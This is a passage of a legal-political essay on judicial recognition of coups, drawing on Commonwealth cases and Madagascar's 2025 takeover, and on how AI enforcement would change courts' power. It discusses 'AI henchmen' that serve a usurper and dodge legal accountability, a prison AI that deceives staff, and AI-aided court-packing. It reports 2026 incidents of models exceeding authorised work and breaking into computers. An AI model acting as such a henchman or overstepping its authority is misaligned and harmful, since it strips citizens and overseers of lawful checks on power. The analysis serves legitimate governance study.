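A regime that fails these tests may still have registered marriages, convicted thieves and enforced contracts, and courts have not treated all such acts as void. In *Madzimbamuto*, Lord Pearce said that judges could recognise an unlawful regime's acts if they met three conditions, which the Fijian court later adopted. The acts must be reasonably required for the ordinary running of the state, must not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and must not directly help the usurpation or be intended to help it. The United States Supreme Court had treated the acts of the Confederate states similarly after the Civil War.

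The doctrine of necessity, a separate ground, allows whoever is in control to deal with a sudden crisis for which the constitution made no adequate provision. The Fijian judges thought it would have covered whatever Bainimarama needed to do to free the hostages and restore order, provided he then returned to the constitution. It could not justify abrogating the constitution permanently. The president of the republic faced no such crisis, so necessity would do little to justify the curfew.

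A court applying Lord Pearce's limits would probably uphold a marriage in the automated registry. It would probably reject a curfew fine if the old constitution protected the right to trade or move about at night and the curfew helped the president keep order against his opponents. Taxes are harder to classify because they pay for hospitals as well as for the machines that keep him in power. Automation could make them harder still, because one computer system might register births, pay pensions and track dissenters. Money spent running it would support both the ordinary business of the state and the usurpation, and a judge might be unable to separate the two.

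## Would judges recognise such an order, and would a refusal matter?

A judge may be convinced that the president's order fails the legal tests and still hesitate to rule against him while he is in power. If she does rule against him, her judgment has no effect until somebody acts on it. Courts have relied on soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out their judgments, but in the republic machines do much of the work of soldiers, police and civil servants.

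### The record after coups

Mahmud discusses thirteen cases from eleven post-colonial jurisdictions. Nigeria's Supreme Court, in *Lakanmi* (1970), was the only court to refuse a usurper who was still in power and able to retaliate. Within two weeks, the military government decreed that its takeover had been a revolution that ended the old legal order, and that the judgment was void. The court gave way in a later case.

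Other refusals carried less risk. The courts of Pakistan, Cyprus and Grenada condemned regimes that had already fallen. The Privy Council, sitting in London, ruled against Ian Smith's government, and the Rhodesian High Court then declared that the ruling did not bind it. Mahmud quotes Kamal Azfar, a writer on Pakistan's constitutional crises, as saying that the courts "have yet to dismount a leader on horseback".

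The Fijian judgment of 2001 came after Mahmud's study and is a real exception, although the government had promised to try to restore constitutional rule if it lost the case.

We probably can't infer from this record how often judges would side with a usurper who had no influence over who the judges were. The judiciary survived the coup in every case Mahmud examined, so his survey leaves out rulers who abolished the courts. Some judges who might have refused had already resigned or lost their posts. The courts also cited one another, so the thirteen cases amount to fewer than thirteen independent observations. Mahmud suspects that judges' own sympathies matter a good deal, but found too little public information to study them systematically.

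### Madagascar in October 2025

A more recent case comes from Madagascar, which is not a common law country. In October 2025, protests over water and power shortages drove President Andry Rajoelina out of the country. On 14 October, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, whose army unit had backed the protesters, announced that the military had taken power. DW reported that the military suspended the High Constitutional Court, the Senate and other institutions. Later that day, the suspended court declared the presidency vacant and invited the colonel to act as head of state.

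According to Reuters' *Madagascar's top court invites army colonel to serve as president* (2025), the court's stated reason was that Rajoelina had left the country and could not perform his duties. APAnews' *Madagascar court names military man interim president* adds that the judges called this a "passive abandonment of power", relied on Article 53 of the constitution and gave the colonel 60 days to organise elections. But the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, points out that when a president abandons power, the constitution passes his functions to the president of the Senate. Oelofse's *Madagascar's coup leader sworn in as president* (2025) reports that the colonel took his oath at the court on 17 October.

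The decision had practical effects abroad. Because a court had handed over power, the Southern African Development Community did not suspend Madagascar, although it had suspended the country after a coup in 2009. The African Union did suspend it, treating the change of government as unconstitutional.

Cooperating with Colonel Randrianirina did not make the judges' positions secure. In December, a presidential decree announced that three of them had resigned. The judges denied resigning, but three people chosen by the junta took their seats, according to International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025). The following May, an opposition member of parliament accused Randrianirina of treason and asked the court to remove him. The court found the request inadmissible because it did not meet the constitutional requirements for removing a head of state, according to Africanews' *Madagascar's top court dismisses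 lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler* (2026), even though Randrianirina had bypassed the constitution to take office.

### Validate, resist, resign or avoid the question

Mahmud identifies four options for a judge after a coup: validating the new regime, declaring it unlawful, resigning, or holding that the question is not for a court to decide.

Most judges asked to rule on an unconstitutional regime have validated it. Some explained that they had little choice, since a court should not make orders that it knows nobody will carry out. Chief Justice Beadle of Rhodesia wrote that a court gets its real authority from the government's enforcement of its judgments. However, validating a regime does not give a judge much protection from it. Anwarul Haq led Pakistan's Supreme Court when it upheld the 1977 coup, but he lost his office in 1981 after declining to swear a new oath to the same regime.

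A judge who declares the regime unlawful stays faithful to the constitution under which they took office. The ruling may also encourage resistance and deter future plotters. But the usurper can void the judgment, as happened in Nigeria, and then appoint judges who will rule in his favour.

A judge who resigns denies the regime approval without issuing a ruling that others must enforce. Two Rhodesian judges, Fieldsend and Young, resigned in 1968. Fieldsend believed that staying would mean accepting the abandonment of the constitution that gave his court its authority. Beadle compared a judge who resigned to a soldier deserting the battlefield. After Fiji's coups of 1987, all the Supreme Court judges refused to transfer their allegiance, and the regime appointed a new judiciary once they had left.

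Mahmud recommends the fourth option, in which judges treat the regime's validity as a question outside their competence. They then avoid endorsing the usurper or provoking him into packing the courts, and they can stay in office and review how he uses his power. In the republic, a judge could decline to rule on the president's constitution and still cancel a pharmacist's fine on the ground that nobody had signed the curfew decree.

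A court that keeps working may be unable to stay neutral. Mahmud cites an American case of 1849 in which Chief Justice Taney held that a court that decides anything at all affirms the authority of the government under which it sits. Mahmud accepts that judges who stay on must at least acknowledge that the new regime is in control. A judge who avoids the constitutional question but routinely convicts curfew breakers gives the president much of what he wants from her.

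### How recognition adds to efficacy

Judges who validate a regime usually present its success as a fact they have found. The legal scholar R.W.M. Dias, whom Mahmud quotes, thought the Rhodesian judges had helped to produce that fact. In his view, they "kept cementing effectiveness" with one decision after another until they could treat the result as objective.

Judges who recognise a usurper apply his law, which Kelsen counts towards efficacy. Officials who are waiting to see which side will win can also tell from the judges' recognition what their colleagues are likely to do. Macdonald, one of the Rhodesian judges, even said that only uncertainty about the High Court's attitude had cast doubt on the government's status. Recognition can also change how other states behave, as it did in southern Africa in 2025.

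Suppose that it takes 1,000 officials to run the republic. Whatever a court said, 300 would work for the president and 300 would refuse, while the other 400 would follow the court. If the court recognises him, he has 700 officials, and if it refuses, he has 300. A judge who recognised him because 700 officials worked for him would be counting 400 who did so only because of her ruling.

Now suppose that machines take over 900 of the jobs and that the remaining 100 officials divide in the same proportions.

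| Who does the work | Jobs done if the court recognises him | Jobs done if it refuses | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officials | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 900 machines that obey only the president, and 100 officials | 970 | 930 | 40 |
| 900 machines that follow the court, and 100 officials | 970 | 30 | 940 |

The figures give all jobs equal weight, though some matter more than others. If the remaining officials include the engineers who keep the machines running, 40 resignations could do a lot of damage. But the table shows why whom the machines obey matters more than how many there are. The court becomes almost irrelevant if they obey only the president, but if they follow the court, it has more power than any court that depends on people.

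### Machines that obey only the president

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call systems of the first kind "AI henchmen" in *Law-Following AI*. A henchman serves its principal, the person it works for, and avoids breaking the law only when getting caught would harm that person more than the crime would benefit them.

A human subordinate also has a personal reason to obey the court. A soldier whom the president orders to arrest a judge must consider that he could be punished if the regime falls, and a ruling that the regime is unlawful makes that danger more concrete. The danger is real, at least for leaders. *Musharraf on Trial* recounts that after General Pervez Musharraf's takeover in Pakistan in 2007, a court held that he had violated the independence of the judiciary and that a coup of this kind justified invoking the law of high treason. A machine has no career to lose and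 cannot go to prison, so it lacks this reason to obey.

The court could order the president himself to stop the machines. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would help, because an AI henchman would look for ways to serve him that don't expose him to punishment for contempt. In the republic, the president may not need that protection, because nobody would be available to jail him if machines also ran the prisons.

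Courts can lose the power to hold such systems accountable without any coup. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The staff would not be liable because the system had deceived them, and in some states the government would also be immune, leaving him with nobody to sue.

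A court's refusal would still have some value against a president whose AI systems enforced his orders. Foreign governments could cite it when they declined to deal with him. If he later lost power, it would help people reclaim their fines and help prosecutors charge him. But judges would probably have less bargaining power while he ruled. Mahmud suggests that usurpers want a court's approval enough to make concessions for it, but a ruler who needs few officials has fewer people to impress.

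### Machines built to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose the opposite design. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders from its principal and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They want the law to impose duties directly on such systems, and to bar a system from certain government jobs unless its makers can demonstrate that it rigorously follows the law. Their proposal concerns future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They described the agents of 2025 as brittle and unreliable.

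Like Forethought, O'Keefe and colleagues regard a would-be dictator's need for human helpers as a safeguard, which AI henchmen would remove and law-following AI systems would preserve. They do not need to settle whether a machine can take Hart's internal point of view, because their argument only requires it to act like somebody who regards the law as binding.

Such machines would do the most good on the morning of the coup, when they would refuse to lock the legislators out, before there was a new order for a court to recognise. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that a government should verify that its agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before it entrusts them with power. The timing matters because a president who has taken control of the machines also controls their inspection.

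*Law-Following AI* includes several ideas for enforcement. Courts could set aside directives from henchmen, as they set aside other unlawful acts of government. Government systems could refuse to deal with any agent without proof that it follows the law. Manufacturers could build chips that ran only certified agents. The first idea would fail in the republic because it depends on somebody obeying the court. The other two could work without a judge, but they would give great power to whoever issued the certificates, and the president might appoint that person.

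### Whose reading of the law?

A law-following machine's usefulness against a coup is limited by how well it determines what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how it should do this. If the machine relied on its own legal reasoning, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the machine to predict what a court would decide, although many rules that bind a government never come before a court. They add that the machine must not take its own misconduct into account, for example by concluding that an act is lawful because it could bribe the judge.

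Prediction has a further problem when the constitution itself is in dispute. Suppose the republic's court follows *Dosso* and asks only whether the new order is efficacious. If the machines predict that the court will recognise the president, they enforce his decrees, which makes the order efficacious, and the court recognises it. If they predict that the court will refuse, they stop enforcing, the order collapses and the court refuses. Either prediction would come true because the machines acted on it, so accuracy gives them no reason to choose one over the other. Ruling out bribery would not help, because the machines would affect the ruling through enforcing decrees, which is their ordinary function.

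Designers could avoid this by tying the machines to the existing constitution until somebody changed it through its own procedures. That is Kelsen's principle of legitimacy without his exception for successful revolutions. It would probably be the strongest protection against the president, but the machines would resist a popular uprising against a tyrant as firmly as they resisted a coup, and they might go on enforcing a constitution that everybody had abandoned.

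Even under this rule, AI systems would still have to interpret the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether such a system should be a textualist, who follows the wording of a law, or a purposivist, who follows its aims. In Madagascar, a system that followed the wording of the constitution would have looked for the president of the Senate, while one that followed the Constitutional Court would have obeyed the colonel. In Rhodesia in 1968, a system would first have had to choose between a court in London and one in Salisbury.

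The president of the United States can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI systems that refused to follow them would intrude on the president's authority. But if the systems always deferred to the president, one who wanted to stage a coup could secure their help by issuing a legal opinion that the constitution permitted it.

Deference to the courts concentrates power too. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country should hear such disputes first. This would reduce the influence of one eccentric or corrupt judge, but it would not help after a usurper had replaced all the judges.

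### What developers' rules say about seizing power

AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it to train them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

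OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment that nobody should use the company's models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", with crimes against humanity among the examples. A coup with massacres would clearly fall under this principle. A bloodless coup might too, depending on how the company interprets "high severity".

Anthropic's rule concerns legitimacy, which is broader than validity. A model that followed it might refuse to work for a usurper even after a court had recognised him, so in principle it could resist a captured judiciary. But the model, following its developer's training, would then be deciding which concentrations of power are illegitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position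 of adjudicating morality very broadly. An article in Lawfare asks where Anthropic, as a company, gets the authority to issue something it calls a constitution.

For the republic, the practical limits may matter more. These documents state what the companies intend, but a model may not always act as intended. They also cover only the companies' own models, so a president who could train his own model, or retrain a stolen one, would not have to follow them. The documents would mainly hinder a plotter who still depended on a commercial supplier.

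### Machines that do not reliably obey anyone

Both designs assume that developers can make a machine do what they want. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems that reliably act as their principals intend. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines both the technical feasibility of law-following AI and its legal foundations. During 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that some of their models had gone beyond their authorised work, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents make it unsafe to assume that a machine policing a curfew would never exceed its orders, though they do not show how often it would.

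Unreliable machines cannot take the place of officials who disobey unlawful orders. A clerk who refuses to collect an unlawful fine sides with the court, but a machine that fails to collect it may do something worse the next day. And if half the city's curfew fines stopped after a judge's ruling, she might not know whether the machines had followed it or broken down.

Unreliable machines could weaken a court's judgment even if the president accepted it. The Fijian government could promise to try to restore constitutional rule because its officials would carry out the promise. But if the republic's machines kept freezing accounts after the president told them to stop, his willingness to obey the court would not be enough.

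Still, a president whose machines are unreliable is probably in a weaker position than one whose machines reliably obey him. He would need people to supervise and repair them, and to take over when they failed. As he came to depend on those people again, a court's refusal would regain some of its effect. Machines that follow orders 99 times in 100 might be good enough for collecting curfew fines but not for guarding the president.

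### When the question never reaches an independent court

The president may avoid an adverse ruling by replacing the judges before the hearing. In Pakistan in 1977, the military regime removed Chief Justice Yaqub Ali two days after his court agreed to hear a challenge to its takeover. In 1981, it required judges to swear a new oath but did not invite all of them to do so, and nineteen lost their posts.

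Musharraf went further in November 2007, when he issued an emergency proclamation as head of the army, although he was already president. JURIST's *Pakistan's Lawless Plight* (2007) argues that this gave him more authority than a constitutional emergency would have. It calls the proclamation incompatible with the constitution, which did not allow an army chief to declare an emergency or anyone to dismiss Supreme Court judges wholesale. SSRC's *Rule of Force vs. Rule of Law in Pakistan* describes the court as the target of the coup.

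AI could make such purges easier. A usurper who dismisses most of the judiciary normally has to find lawyers willing to replace the judges, or let ordinary cases pile up. With machine judges he could reopen the courts the next morning, and a mass resignation like the one in Fiji would cause little disruption. He might also need to dismiss fewer judges. If he could use surveillance systems to predict how each judge would vote, he could assign the constitutional case to the three who favoured him and leave the rest to hear ordinary cases.

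A court's recognition is valuable to a usurper partly because people believe the judges could have refused. If the judges are AI systems and everybody knows he can retrain them overnight, their approval may not persuade anyone who was in doubt.

The other way to avoid the question is to take power by constitutional means. An executive coup may never meet Kelsen's definition of a revolution, because each step can follow the constitution's procedures. If the republic's president had gained his powers this way before handing enforcement to his machines, he could defend the curfew as an ordinary use of statutory power. No court would need to ask whether a new order had become efficacious, because the old one would never have officially ended.

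A takeover that begins with soldiers can also take constitutional form, as in Madagascar. The court declared the presidency vacant and swore in the colonel, so anyone who challenged him had to contest the court's ruling as well as the coup.

A determined court could judge the order by its substance, even if it was set up through correct legal procedures. The Pakistani court that linked Musharraf's takeover to treason held that judicial independence was part of the constitution's basic structure and inviolable. On that reasoning, a legislature could not lawfully vote to make the president's AI systems the final judges of his own acts. But a court can rule this way only while its judges are still independent, so a patient ruler would delay that vote until they no longer were.

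### A forecast for each arrangement

No court has faced such a case, so these forecasts are a matter of judgement. They assume that the president has broken the constitution openly, has controlled the republic for a year and has no rival with a real chance of removing him.

In the first arrangement, the human judges would probably recognise his order. A reasonable estimate is four chances in five. Mahmud's record alone would suggest a higher figure, but some courts now require willing acceptance, and the Fijian judges enforced that requirement. If the judges refused and the machines obeyed only the president, he would probably ignore the ruling or replace the court. If the machines followed the court, refusal would very likely end his rule, so he would try to change the machines or the judges first.

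In the second arrangement, machine judges trained by the president would almost certainly recognise him, but their ruling would carry little weight with anyone who knew how he had trained them. The human ministers would matter more. If they could still switch the machines off, a refusal by several of them could achieve what a court's refusal once did. Law-following judges tied to the old constitution would reject his decrees, and his order would probably fail quickly if the enforcement machines applied the same reading of the law.

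The third arrangement leaves no human judges in the country, so foreign governments and courts would have to decide how to treat the president's acts. They would probably disagree, as African organisations did over Madagascar, with many dealing with him because he controlled the territory. This arrangement is also the least likely to last the year, because he would have no officials to fall back on if his machines were unreliable.
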